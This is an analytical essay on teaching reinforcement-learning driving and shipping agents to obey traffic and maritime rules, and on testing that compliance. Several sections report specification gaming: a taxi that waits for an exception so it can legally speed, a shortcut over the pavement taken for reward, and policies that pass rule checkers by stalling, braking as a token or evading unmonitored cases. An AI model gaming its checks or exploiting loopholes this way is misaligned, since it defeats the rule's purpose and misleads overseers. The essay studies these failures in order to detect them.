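Many reward machines stop too soon to teach an agent how to behave after a violation. In Xu and colleagues' machine, a violation is final, so the car has no reason to behave well after its first mistake. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) reset the automaton after each violation. For a duty to do something at a particular moment or before a deadline, the automaton returns to its starting state so that it can detect the next breach. For a duty that continues over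 time, it returns to the state just before the breach, so the agent is penalized repeatedly for as long as the breach lasts.

One approach describes violations and exceptions in temporal logic and penalizes the violations. The reason for not rewarding compliance instead comes from an earlier paper, *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024). In its example, a travelling merchant must not take wood from trees and earns a reward r at every step that does not break the ban, including steps with no tree nearby. With a discount factor of 0.9, r must be above about 103 to make obeying the ban worthwhile. But if r is above about 60, the merchant does better by lingering among bandits to collect the reward than by finishing the journey, so no value of r works. A penalty that applies only when the merchant takes wood gives no such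 reason to linger.

An agent also needs practice at recovering from breaches, and the better it obeys the main rule, the less practice it gets. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the researchers forced their agent to make the wrong move and then verified whether it had the follow-up duty in the resulting state. Engineers could use a similar method to provide practice in training by starting some episodes with the car already in the junction.

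### A taxi that waited for an excuse

Alcaraz built π-NoCCHIO, a system that trains agents on rules with exceptions. It contains a model of each interested party, such as a taxi company and the police, and each model supplies arguments for or against applying a rule. For example, the taxi company's model supplies the argument that taxis are exempt from a ban on stopping on the road. The police model supplies the counterargument that a parking space is free nearby, which defeats the exemption and restores the ban. A program determines which arguments remain undefeated and, if the taxi has broken a rule that is still in force, sends it a violation signal of −1.

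Like Neufeld's ranked Pac-Man agent, the taxi puts avoiding violations first and reward second. After training, the company and the police can remove their models from the taxi, which keeps their reasoning private.

If the arguments are evenly balanced, the system uses an order of preference among the parties. If that does not resolve the tie, it treats the rule as not applying, which leaves the taxi free to act. For right of way, treating the rule as applying by default would be safer.

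Alcaraz tested the system on a ten-by-ten grid, where a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a building. The taxi was not allowed to drive on the pavement, speed or stop on the road. Late taxis were exempt from the ban on speeding, and a taxi counted as late if it had a passenger in the evening. After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation.

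In another version, time spent without a passenger carried no penalty. The taxi again committed no violations and earned the maximum of 140.5 points, but it did so by waiting until evening, when it could legally speed.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, which means bringing about an exception, or waiting for one, to escape a rule. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed to go outside. A violation count cannot detect norm avoidance, since the taxi that waited for evening and one that had a genuine reason to hurry both have no violations.

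To discourage it, Alcaraz holds an agent responsible for putting a rule out of force if another available action would have made that less likely. Three methods build on this idea:

- Lex ranks avoiding violations first, then avoiding departures from rules that the agent itself put out of force, and reward last.
- Lex-C also prefers a fully compliant route to the goal if there is one.
- Lex-O adds an allowance for agents that put a rule out of force while pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, an energy agent may share power with its neighbours and thereby qualify to buy more from the national grid.

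Alcaraz compared these methods on six small problems. Maximising reward alone produced the desired behaviour in one, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. The problems have only a few states and no uncertainty, and Alcaraz both designed them and defined the desired behaviour. The results show that the methods work as designed in simple cases, but are weak evidence about traffic, where it is much harder to tell whether a tram is late because it wasted time or because a passenger needed help to board.

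### Three ships and two duties

The COLREGs set out the duties to give way and to stand on for two vessels at a time. Three vessels form three pairs and five form ten, so these duties can easily conflict.

Suppose a ship is heading north, with ship B approaching from its right, heading west, and ship C from its left, heading east. The northbound ship must give way to B but stand on for C, which means keeping its course. Under Krasowski and Althoff's formulas, a ship giving way must turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within 130 seconds, while a ship standing on must not turn 10 degrees or more. If both encounters last past that deadline, no course satisfies both formulas. A mask that combined them would leave no permitted action, which is one reason their proof covers only two vessels.

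Slowing down doesn't solve the problem either. It could let B pass ahead, but the northbound ship's duty to C includes holding its speed, and C may be planning to pass just behind it.

The northbound ship has good reason to put B first, because B is itself a stand-on vessel and will hold its course. If the northbound ship does nothing, neither ship will act to prevent a collision. C already has a duty to keep clear and can adjust when it sees the turn. The COLREGs do not set this order, but leave such cases to their general clause on special circumstances and to the judgement of the officer in charge.

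An engineer who adopts this order must still choose between a strict ranking of duties and weights that add up, both of which Hatschka and colleagues allow. If giving way has a weight of 3 and each duty to stand on has a weight of 1, the ship gives way to B if it is the stand-on vessel for at most two others. With three others there is a tie, and with four the program would hold course towards B. A strict ranking avoids this absurd result.

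*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld et al.) treats each rule as a separate objective in training and calculates penalties that enforce a given order of priority. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler later wrote that this calculation depends on the sets of states and actions being fairly small, so they search for suitable penalties by trial and error instead. They also relax the strict order of priority. A strict order can make an agent neglect its task, as Neufeld's ranked agent did in the larger maze. With either method, somebody still has to decide which duty should come first.

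### Four fallbacks

When no rule settles the case, an agent can stop, minimise risk, follow a default order or ask a person.

Stopping is often the safest choice for a slow car, and it gives other systems time to help. But if all four cars at a junction stop and wait, none of them moves. On a motorway, a stationary car is a danger. A loaded container ship cannot stop quickly, and even slowing down may mislead a vessel that expects it to hold its speed.

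When an agent cannot stop, it can minimise risk instead. Krasowski and Althoff's emergency controller for ships does this. It worked well in testing, but they could not formally verify it. The method depends on predicting what other vessels will do, which gets harder with each additional ship. At the junction, minimising risk may fail in the same way as stopping, because waiting is the least risky choice for each car on its own.

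A default order breaks the deadlock. For instance, the car from the north could always go first. The ordinary rule then settles the rest, because one of the remaining cars no longer has anyone on its right. This takes almost no computation, but it only works if everyone follows the same order. If one manufacturer gives priority to the north and another to the east, two cars will enter at once, and human drivers won't know about either convention.

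Cars can also break the tie without agreeing on an order. If each waits a random whole number of seconds from 1 to 10, there is an 81 per cent chance that one car's wait is shorter than all the others. If the shortest wait is tied, the cars draw again. This method adds a few seconds' delay, and human drivers at the junction can't tell which car is about to move.

Asking a person brings in judgement the agent lacks, but it takes time. A car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so it usually has to stop and wait for an answer. A ship on the open sea may have several minutes. The company also needs enough staff to answer when many vehicles get stuck at once. The answer can also be wrong, as it was when a remote assistant misjudged a school bus.

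The agent must also have learned to act on a decision about whether a rule applies. Alcaraz let a human operator override the status of a rule and simulated this in training by enforcing the speed limit with a probability of 10 per cent even when the exception applied. The taxi learned to respect these interventions. An attacker could use the same channel to switch rules off, so Alcaraz suggests protecting the most sensitive ones from any override.

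A car can reasonably stop if it is safe to do so, then apply a published default order, and call a person if that fails. A ship may have to manoeuvre to reduce the risk while it waits for a person to answer.

### Breaking a rule on the agent's own judgement

Many apparent breaches are lawful. The COLREGs permit departing from their rules to avoid immediate danger, and German traffic law permits a driver to cross the line to get past a blocked lane. An agent that relies on such a provision is applying the law, though it still has to judge whether the provision's conditions are met. The disagreement is about cases that no provision covers.

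One argument for leaving room for judgement is that legislators cannot foresee everything, and strict obedience sometimes makes matters worse. Alcaraz notes that a violation now may be preferable if it prevents a worse one that would otherwise become unavoidable. Talamini and colleagues defended treating traffic rules as guidelines for a similar reason. Human drivers make such choices, and courts can excuse them afterwards.

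A trained agent's judgement consists of estimates shaped by its reward. In one of Alcaraz's tests, a taxi with a tolerance of one expected violation took a short cut over the pavement to gain more reward, although there was no emergency. If designers specify how many rules an agent may break, but not under what conditions, it will probably break them for convenience. A bad judgement can also affect more vehicles than a human driver's would, because the same policy may control thousands of them.

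Alcaraz also argues that people are entitled to use a loophole, even if it defeats the purpose of a rule, and that a law against this might also prevent sincere dog lovers from adopting dogs. Artificial agents have no such entitlement, so their designers can hold them to a higher standard than staying within the rules. This argument is persuasive about deliberately seeking exceptions, but it doesn't cover what an agent should do when obeying a rule would cause harm.

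On present evidence, agents should not have a general power to break rules when they judge it best. Engineers should write exceptions in advance and tie them to conditions that a separate program can check. They should include a narrow exception for immediate danger, and people should review every use of it. With these limits, a car will sometimes wait behind an obstacle that any human driver would pass. But people soon complain about a stuck car, and engineers can then add the missing exception, whereas a car that breaks rules too readily may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt.

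## Whether people can predict what the trained agent will do

When automated cars wait for random lengths of time, human drivers can't predict which one will move first. This is a serious drawback, because right-of-way rules exist partly so that road users can predict one another.

### The crossing game

Two cars reach a crossing at the same moment, and each driver decides whether to go or yield without knowing what the other will do. Going while the other yields is worth 2, and yielding while the other goes is worth 0. If both yield, each loses 1 for the wasted time. If both go, they crash and each loses 100. In each cell, the first number is for car 1 and the second for car 2:

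| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | −100, −100 | 2, 0 |
| **Car 1 yields** | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither driver can do better by changing only her own choice. In one, car 1 goes and car 2 yields, and in the other they do the reverse. Nothing in the payoffs favours either outcome.

Without a rule, the drivers may leave it to chance. Suppose each goes with probability p. This is stable only if going and yielding are worth the same on average:

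2(1 − p) − 100p = −(1 − p)

The solution is p = 3/103, or about 2.9 per cent. Both drivers then wait in about 94 per cent of their meetings ((100/103)²) and crash in about one in 1,180 ((3/103)²). Each driver's average payoff is −0.97. Even a driver who always yields to someone who expects it does better, because her payoff is 0.

Priority to the right selects one of the two stable outcomes. Priority to the left would work equally well, as long as everyone knew about it. But the driver on the right benefits only if she expects the other car to yield. If she thinks the other car will go with probability q, her expected payoff is 2 − 102q from going and −1 + q from waiting. She should therefore go only if q is below 3/103, so she has to be more than 97 per cent sure that the other car will yield. If the payoff from a crash is −1,000 instead of −100, she has to be 99.7 per cent sure.

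Suppose an automated car yields at 95 per cent of the crossings where it has to, and other drivers can't tell in advance when it will. For the driver on the right, the expected payoff is then −3.1 for going and −0.95 for waiting, so she waits. The automated car usually waits too, so the rule doesn't save either of them time.

### Yielding so that others notice

Real drivers can watch each other approach, so they don't have to rely on general expectations alone. An agent's legibility is how easily other people can tell from its movements what it is about to do, and an agent can comply with a rule without being legible.

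Suppose a car that has to yield approaches the line at 50 km/h. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it has to start about 32 metres before the line. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it can stay at 50 km/h for another 1.4 seconds and start braking 12 metres before the line. It stops in the same place either way, so a rule checker that tests only whether the car entered the junction passes both.

Whether a car has visibly slowed makes a large difference to another driver deciding whether to go. Suppose she believes that 90 per cent of cars will yield. By the time she has to decide, 80 per cent of the cars that will yield have visibly slowed, but only 5 per cent of those that won't. If the car has slowed, the probability that it will yield rises to about 99 per cent, and she can go. If it hasn't, the probability falls to about 65 per cent, and she has to stop even though the car will probably yield.

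Engineers can reward early braking, or penalise hard braking so that the agent brakes sooner. In the example, early braking delays the car by at most 1.4 seconds, and not at all if it has to wait at the line anyway. A bigger problem arises if the agent learns to slow down at every junction, including those where it has priority, because people can then no longer predict what the car will do when it slows.

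Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found some evidence of this problem. They trained one driving policy that could take on different styles, then tested it in simulated traffic that followed simple programmed rules. The cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic provokes dangerous encounters, although they did not test this explanation separately.

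At sea, a large turn serves the same purpose as early braking, but it makes the route longer. A ship that leaves its direct course at 20 degrees and returns at the same angle travels about 6 per cent further on that stretch. Over 2 kilometres this adds about 130 metres, or 26 seconds at 5 m/s, which is a small delay for a manoeuvre that the officer on the other ship can recognise.

Engineers can also train the agent to stay close to the way people drive. They then don't have to work out what makes each manoeuvre legible, but the agent may copy people's illegal habits along with the useful ones.

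### How people respond to automated cars

People also learn what to expect from automated cars and adjust their own driving. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for such adjustments in recordings made by Waymo robotaxis. They compared 706 cases in which a driver moved into the lane just ahead of the Waymo car with 3,172 in which a driver moved in just ahead of another car nearby.

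| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may exploit the automated car because they know it won't speed up to close the gap, or they may have learned that it brakes smoothly and reliably, so that a shorter gap is safe enough. The researchers think both explanations may apply, and they interpret the higher relative speed of drivers cutting in ahead of the Waymo car as a sign of exploitation.

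The speeds are weak evidence that drivers push in front of the Waymo car wherever they can. In 91.4 per cent of the cases involving the Waymo car, the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not closing at that moment. A driver who is pulling away needs less room. The smaller share of gaps under 5 metres also fits poorly with that idea of drivers pushing in. The reported median of the smallest distance during the manoeuvre, 12.10 metres, is larger than the median gap at its start, which is impossible if the researchers measured both as they describe. The study suggests that people treat the Waymo car differently, but the size of the difference and the reason for it are uncertain.

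Exploitation is plausible because when everyone knows that a car always yields, any other driver in the crossing game gets 2 for going and −1 for waiting, whoever has priority. Alhuraish and colleagues cite Millard-Ball, who used game theory to predict widespread exploitation of such cars for this reason. A car that always yields is perfectly predictable, but it can wait a long time at a busy junction even when it has the right to go. At sea, a stand-on vessel that always yielded would breach its duty to hold its course and speed.

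A driving-simulator experiment supports the idea that drivers adapt. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear formula that predicts a driver's acceleration from the movements of both cars. Drivers' responses differed significantly depending on whether the automated car yielded, did not yield, or reacted to what they did. If engineers train an agent against a fixed model of human drivers, people may therefore drive differently from that model once they have met the agent.

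### Rear-end crashes

If automated cars brake in ways that people don't expect, drivers behind them should run into them more often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crash reports that operators file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. Among rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human-driven vehicles is 1, since a typical rear-end crash has one vehicle in each role.

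This ratio has two possible causes. Suppose that over some distance, human-driven cars strike the car ahead 10 times and are struck from behind 10 times. Automated cars would have a ratio of 0.12 if they struck the car ahead 1.2 times and were struck from behind 10 times, because they are better at not hitting the car ahead. They would have the same ratio if they struck the car ahead 2.4 times and were struck from behind 20 times, which is twice as often as human-driven cars.

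Jang found no evidence in the data that abrupt braking explains part of the result. In several other types of crash, the automated car was standing still at impact far more often than human-driven cars in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, for example, 64.7 per cent of automated cars were standing still, compared with 6.3 per cent of human-driven ones. Rear-end crashes did not follow this pattern, as 52.1 per cent of automated cars were standing still, compared with 64.6 per cent of human-driven ones.

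But this doesn't rule out abrupt braking. A car that brakes sharply in moving traffic may well be struck before it stops, so we would expect fewer stationary cars among the cars hit, as the figures show. The difference could also reflect where and when the cars drive. A better test would count how often other vehicles rear-end automated cars per kilometre and record how hard each car was braking. Jang's method doesn't use mileage, so that it can include operators that don't publish it. Overall, automated cars may still be safer. Jang cites a study by Teoh and colleagues in which driverless Waymo cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

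### Conventions learned from copies

In self-play, the agent trains in traffic where other cars run the same policy. The traffic improves along with the policy, and engineers don't need recordings of people. The method has worked well in games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. At a crossing, however, the two cars have to coordinate, and several conventions work equally well. The copies might learn that the car from the right goes first, or the faster car, or the slightly nearer one. If the reward covers only arriving and avoiding collisions, each convention gets the same reward, so training doesn't favor the legal one.

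Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy in this way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, for the equivalent of 57 years of driving. They rewarded progress and good lane position and penalised collisions and running red lights, but they did not penalise failures to yield. They then set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. The side road had a line where its car was required to give way.

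There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the car on the main road wrongly yielded to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The copies had found a way to settle who goes first that had almost nothing to do with the legal marking. A human driver on the side road who waited as the law requires could face an automated car on the main road that was also waiting.

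Other habits would surprise people too. The policy moved into the correct lane only 1 to 3 seconds before a left turn. When a pedestrian was walking across a crosswalk, the car usually passed behind them instead of stopping, and in 15 per cent of cases it drove in front of them. In CARLA, where programmed cars made up the traffic, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it, and then it and the oncoming car both braked and never moved again.

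The strongest results for self-play come from Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained in Gigaflow on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. The policy got the best scores at the time on three driving benchmarks without training on any recordings of human driving. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

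Gigaflow differs from the Tartu system in two ways that matter here. Its reward included a penalty for running stop signs as well as red lights. Its cars also differed more from one another than copies usually do, because each received randomly chosen weights for the parts of its reward, and no car could see the weights of the others. Some drove cautiously, while a few were willing to drive against the traffic. The policy therefore had to cope with partners it could not fully predict. (The Tartu team also randomised the weights, so this alone was evidently not enough to produce lawful yielding.)

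These results don't show that people could predict what a Gigaflow car will do. According to Sisask and colleagues, the figure for the distance between incidents comes from a self-play test, so the other cars were copies of the one being tested. Programs controlled the other cars in the benchmarks, although in one benchmark those cars followed paths that human drivers had taken. One benchmark's score also didn't include red-light violations. The results are good evidence that self-play can produce a car that avoids collisions with many kinds of traffic, but that is a different skill from behaving as other drivers expect.

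Policies trained with less variety do much worse outside their own population. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies in self-play for 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals. One policy with a simple reward almost never caused a collision among copies of itself, but it caused collisions about ten times as often in traffic controlled by a standard car-following program, and further training did not steadily reduce that rate. The rate was highest when the other cars replayed human trajectories. Those cars could not react, which may explain some of the increase, but the gap was also large in the programmed traffic, which could react.

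Mixing copies of the agent with other traffic is an obvious remedy, but it does not automatically help. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained as the only learning car with one trained alongside up to ten copies of itself and recorded and programmed traffic. The policy trained with copies performed about as well on average, but not consistently better, despite receiving twice as many training updates.

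### Adding a little human driving

*SPACeR* (2025) points out that policies that maximise reward in self-play may behave unpredictably to people, and uses a large model of human driving to pull them back. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human driving this takes. They first trained a policy, the anchor, to imitate a small set of recordings. They then trained a second policy in self-play with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, plus a penalty for differing from the anchor:

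penalty = λ × Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a))

Here τ(a) is the anchor's probability of taking action a, π(a) is the new policy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, runs over all actions. If the anchor yields with a probability of 0.9, a policy that yields with a probability of 0.8 has a penalty of about 0.04λ, while one that yields with a probability of 0.1 has a penalty of about 1.76λ. A small gain in reward can therefore justify a slight departure from human habits, but doing the opposite requires a much larger gain.

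Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed recorded movements:

| | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of recordings | With 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

The policies trained with the penalty kept larger distances and yielded at intersections more readily. Their collisions were also less severe, with 2 per cent above 15 mph (24 km/h), compared with 23.3 per cent for self-play alone. Their trips took longer, averaging 6.4 seconds (64 steps) instead of 3.8 seconds (38 steps). Much of this slowdown is not a real drawback, because the self-play reward contained no speed limit and the policy drove very fast. The car also left the road twice as often, which is a worse drawback.

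The result is promising, but the test's design partly favours human-like driving. Replayed drivers can't brake or swerve, so a car that arrives earlier than the recorded car did may meet vehicles that would have reacted to it in real traffic. An agent can also learn to avoid replayed cars without becoming predictable. When the team trained policies directly against replayed traffic, the at-fault collision rate fell to 0.2–0.3 per cent in that traffic but rose to 0.8–1.2 per cent when the policies drove among copies of themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't know how well the results carry over to real roads.

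It is also unclear whether the human data record human driving. The anchor learned only from the movements of the Waymo car that made the recordings. Alhuraish and colleagues, who used the same collection of recordings, treated that car as automated. If software was driving, the anchor copied a careful automated car rather than an ordinary driver. The reduction in collisions would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence about human conventions.

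### The rolling-stop recall

Human-like driving can also be illegal. In October 2020, Tesla released a driver-assistance update that let some of its cars roll through all-way stops, where every approach has a stop sign. Many human drivers do the same, as the German stop-sign recordings showed.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, lists the conditions under which the car would go through an all-way stop without fully stopping. The owner had to have switched the function on, and the car had to be approaching the stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It had to have a clear view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

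Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function through a software update. According to the filing, the decision was voluntary and Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. The stated defect was that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Engineers had chosen this behaviour and written conditions for it, rather than a policy having learned it in training. A year later, 362,758 Teslas were recalled, and Fortune (2023) reports that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections again included failing to come to a complete stop.

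The policy trained in Tartu behaved similarly, although it used no human data. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent of them, the car had no other vehicle to deal with, and a reward that covers only progress and collisions gives an agent no incentive to stop at an empty junction. In 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the stop sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

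### Following custom or following the law

The argument for following local custom is that people predict other drivers from what drivers usually do, and few have the traffic code in mind. Censi and colleagues list "appearing natural" and fitting the local driving culture among the demands on a self-driving car. They mention the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left as soon as the light goes green, ahead of oncoming traffic that has priority. Where oncoming drivers expect this and hold back, a car that waits for them may cause brief confusion. Similarly, a driver who expects the car in front to roll through a stop sign may run into it when it stops.

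The case for following the law is that everyone can look it up. Customs differ between towns and between drivers in the same town, and visitors and children may not know them. In the crossing game, a driver had to be more than 97 per cent sure of what the other would do, and few customs are that uniform. People don't obey the law that uniformly either, but a manufacturer can make its cars follow a published rule almost every time, and people can learn to rely on that.

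The rolling stop is a poor example of how following custom can make a car more predictable. Tesla's conditions allowed it only when the car detected no relevant road users nearby, so hardly anyone needed to predict what the car would do, except perhaps a driver behind. The passengers saved a second or two. The people most at risk were those the car had failed to detect, and a full stop would have given them and the car more time to react. The regulator's objection was sound even though nobody had reported a crash.

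In harder cases, lawful driving does surprise someone. The car can often prevent this by obeying the law more visibly. If the driver behind doesn't expect a full stop, the car can brake earlier and more gently, which adds a few seconds to the trip. If lawful behaviour still causes collisions, the manufacturer should take the evidence to the regulator and ask for a rule change, because a private exception would leave other road users guessing which cars follow the rule.

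Custom remains a good guide wherever the law leaves a choice, such as how fast to pull away or how much room to leave. Censi and colleagues suggest using local traffic to learn values such as how much clearance to leave around an obstacle, while keeping the rules that protect safety at the top of the rulebook. If engineers also put the right-of-way rule at the top, a car in Boston could pull away as quickly as the cars around it but would still wait for oncoming traffic before turning left.

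## Testing compliance before release and monitoring it in service

A manufacturer that wants its cars to wait for oncoming traffic before turning left also has to find out whether they do. The work has four stages:

1. Before training, engineers audit the reward by calculating which behaviour it favours.
2. After training, they test the policy on encounters it has not met before.
3. They search for encounters in which the policy breaks the rule.
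4. Once the vehicles are in service, they count violations and the situations in which a violation was possible.

### Auditing the reward

An audit needs no trained agent. The engineer writes down two courses of events that anyone would rank the same way, adds up the rewards for each, and sees whether the better one scores higher. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, include this comparison among eight sanity checks:

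1. Does the reward pay for a way of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, instead of for a result?
2. Does it rank pairs of trips as people would?
3. How much risk of a crash does it accept?
4. Has a trained policy found bad behaviour that pays?
5. Does the reward leave out a result that matters?
6. Does it count the same result twice?
7. Did the engineers tune it by watching what the agent did?
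8. Does the published description omit something, such as the discount factor?

A failure on any of the first four points to a fault in the reward. Knox and colleagues treat the others as warnings.

The second check is easy to apply to the priority-to-the-right rule. Suppose a car loses 1 point for each step of waiting, gains 10 for crossing and loses 5 for failing to give way. If it has to wait four steps, waiting is worth −4 + 10 = 6 and pulling out at once is worth −5 + 10 = 5, so the reward passes. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth only 3.1 while pulling out is still worth 5, so the reward fails. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting because researchers mostly use it to help the learning method, rather than because they think a late crash matters less. An engineer should do the calculation both ways, since the agent learns from the discounted version.

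For the third check, the engineer looks for the point at which the reward treats a gamble and a safe choice as equally good. Suppose waiting is worth 6.2, and pulling out is worth 9 if all goes well and −50 if the cars collide. With q as the probability of a collision, the two are equal when

9(1 − q) − 50q = 6.2.

The break-even crash probability is about 4.7 per cent. An agent trained on this reward will pull out whenever it expects fewer than one crash in 21 attempts, a risk no licensing authority would accept from a learner driver.

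Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail, largely by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards preferred the crash. The team also worked out how many kilometres between crashes would make driving exactly as good as staying parked. None of the nine required a safer driver than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine belonged to a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

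The other checks revealed similar problems. Thirteen of the 19 reward functions clearly rewarded particular ways of driving. All eight teams that described how they designed their reward had tuned it by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully specified the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run.

These findings cover only research rewards from 2021 and earlier, so they aren't evidence about the software in today's robotaxis. But the fault also appears in later research. The 2025 reward under which a car could gain more by running a red light than by waiting would have failed the second check.

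Researchers can defend a mild collision penalty by arguing that an untrained agent penalized heavily for every crash learns to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low weight and raising it as the driving improves, until it reaches the value the designers want. The audit then applies to the final value. This seems better than keeping the weight low, because an agent's poor driving early in training is no reason to tolerate crashes from the finished product.

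### Passing the checker without obeying the rule

An audit covers only the comparisons someone thought to make, so the trained policy needs its own test. The test encounters should come from junctions or waters absent from training. With a random split, two recordings of nearly the same encounter, made a few seconds apart at one junction, could end up with one in training and the other in the test.

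Even on new encounters, a policy can get a perfect score from the rule checker without doing what the rule is for:

| What the policy does | Why it passes | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | It never enters the junction | Trips completed, and time spent waiting when nobody is coming |
| Avoids the triggering condition | The rule never applies | How often the rule comes to apply from fixed starting positions |
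| Brakes as a token | The checker asks only whether the car slowed | Whether the other party went first without having to brake |
| Stays just inside the threshold | The number is on the right side | The spread of the measured values |

An oversized penalty usually makes an agent stall, and a test for yielding that checks only for braking encourages the agent to brake without giving way. Avoidance is harder to judge. A car that makes a long detour around every busy junction has learned something useless, but a ship that changes course before any risk of collision exists has broken no rule, and most officers would call it good seamanship. A low number of encounters is therefore a reason to check the routes, but not in itself a fault.

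Engineers can detect a policy that stays just inside a threshold by plotting its behaviour. If a formula requires a turn of at least 20 degrees and nine turns in ten fall between 20 and 21, the agent has learned to aim for the threshold. Most of its turns would fail if the threshold were raised to 22 degrees for one test run. This does no harm on its own, since nobody on the other ship could tell 20 degrees from 19, but it is a warning that the agent will also find any gap in the formula.

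### A second checker

The checker that supplied the training signal is a poor test of the trained agent's compliance when used alone, because training removes violations that the checker detects but leaves those it misses.

A checker can miss 5 per cent of violations before training and all of them afterwards, even if its code doesn't change. For example, it might, like the German junction formula, miss cases in which the other driver has to brake hard at 30 metres but has eased off by 15. If a policy fails to yield in 20 per cent of encounters before training, and one in twenty of those failures is of this kind, the checker records 19 per cent, which is close enough. Training then penalises every violation except this kind. Because cutting in at 30 metres saves time and isn't penalised, the policy does it more often, and may end up doing it in 20 per cent of encounters while the checker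 records no violations.

A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. A separate team should write it from the legal text, without copying the first team's thresholds. In simulation, it can use the true positions of all road users instead of camera images. If the first checker measures what the car did, the second can also measure the effect on the other party, such as how hard another driver had to brake. A person with legal training should review every encounter on which the two disagree, plus a random sample of those that both passed, since both may have missed the same violation.

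The second checker has to stay out of training. If engineers adjust the reward until this checker also finds no violations, they are indirectly training the agent to pass it, though more slowly than if it were part of the reward.

### Violations per encounter

A count of violations means little without the amount of driving involved, which companies and regulators often measure by distance. California, for example, requires test operators to report miles per disengagement, the average distance driven before the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that this figure ignores how difficult the driving was. It also depends on safety drivers' habits, because a driver who takes over early will lower the miles per disengagement and may raise the miles per collision.

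Counting failures per mile is especially misleading for right of way. Consider two cars that have each driven 100,000 miles and failed to give way ten times, so their failure rates per mile are the same. One drove mostly on motorways and had to give way 50 times, so it failed 20 per cent of the time. The other drove in a town and had to give way 20,000 times, so it failed 0.05 per cent of the time.

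Testers should measure compliance per encounter in which the rule applied, with a separate rate for each duty and each kind of road user. They should fix the starting positions before the policy can influence them and report how many starts led to such an encounter. Otherwise, a policy could improve its rate by avoiding difficult encounters.

Even a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a policy breaks a rule with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no violation in 1,000 of them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

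(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

Zero violations in 1,000 encounters are still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. A fleet with 10,000 such encounters a day could therefore break the rule about 30 times a day. When there are no violations, dividing 3 by the number of encounters gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation. A single violation among the 1,000 raises the limit to about 0.47 per cent.

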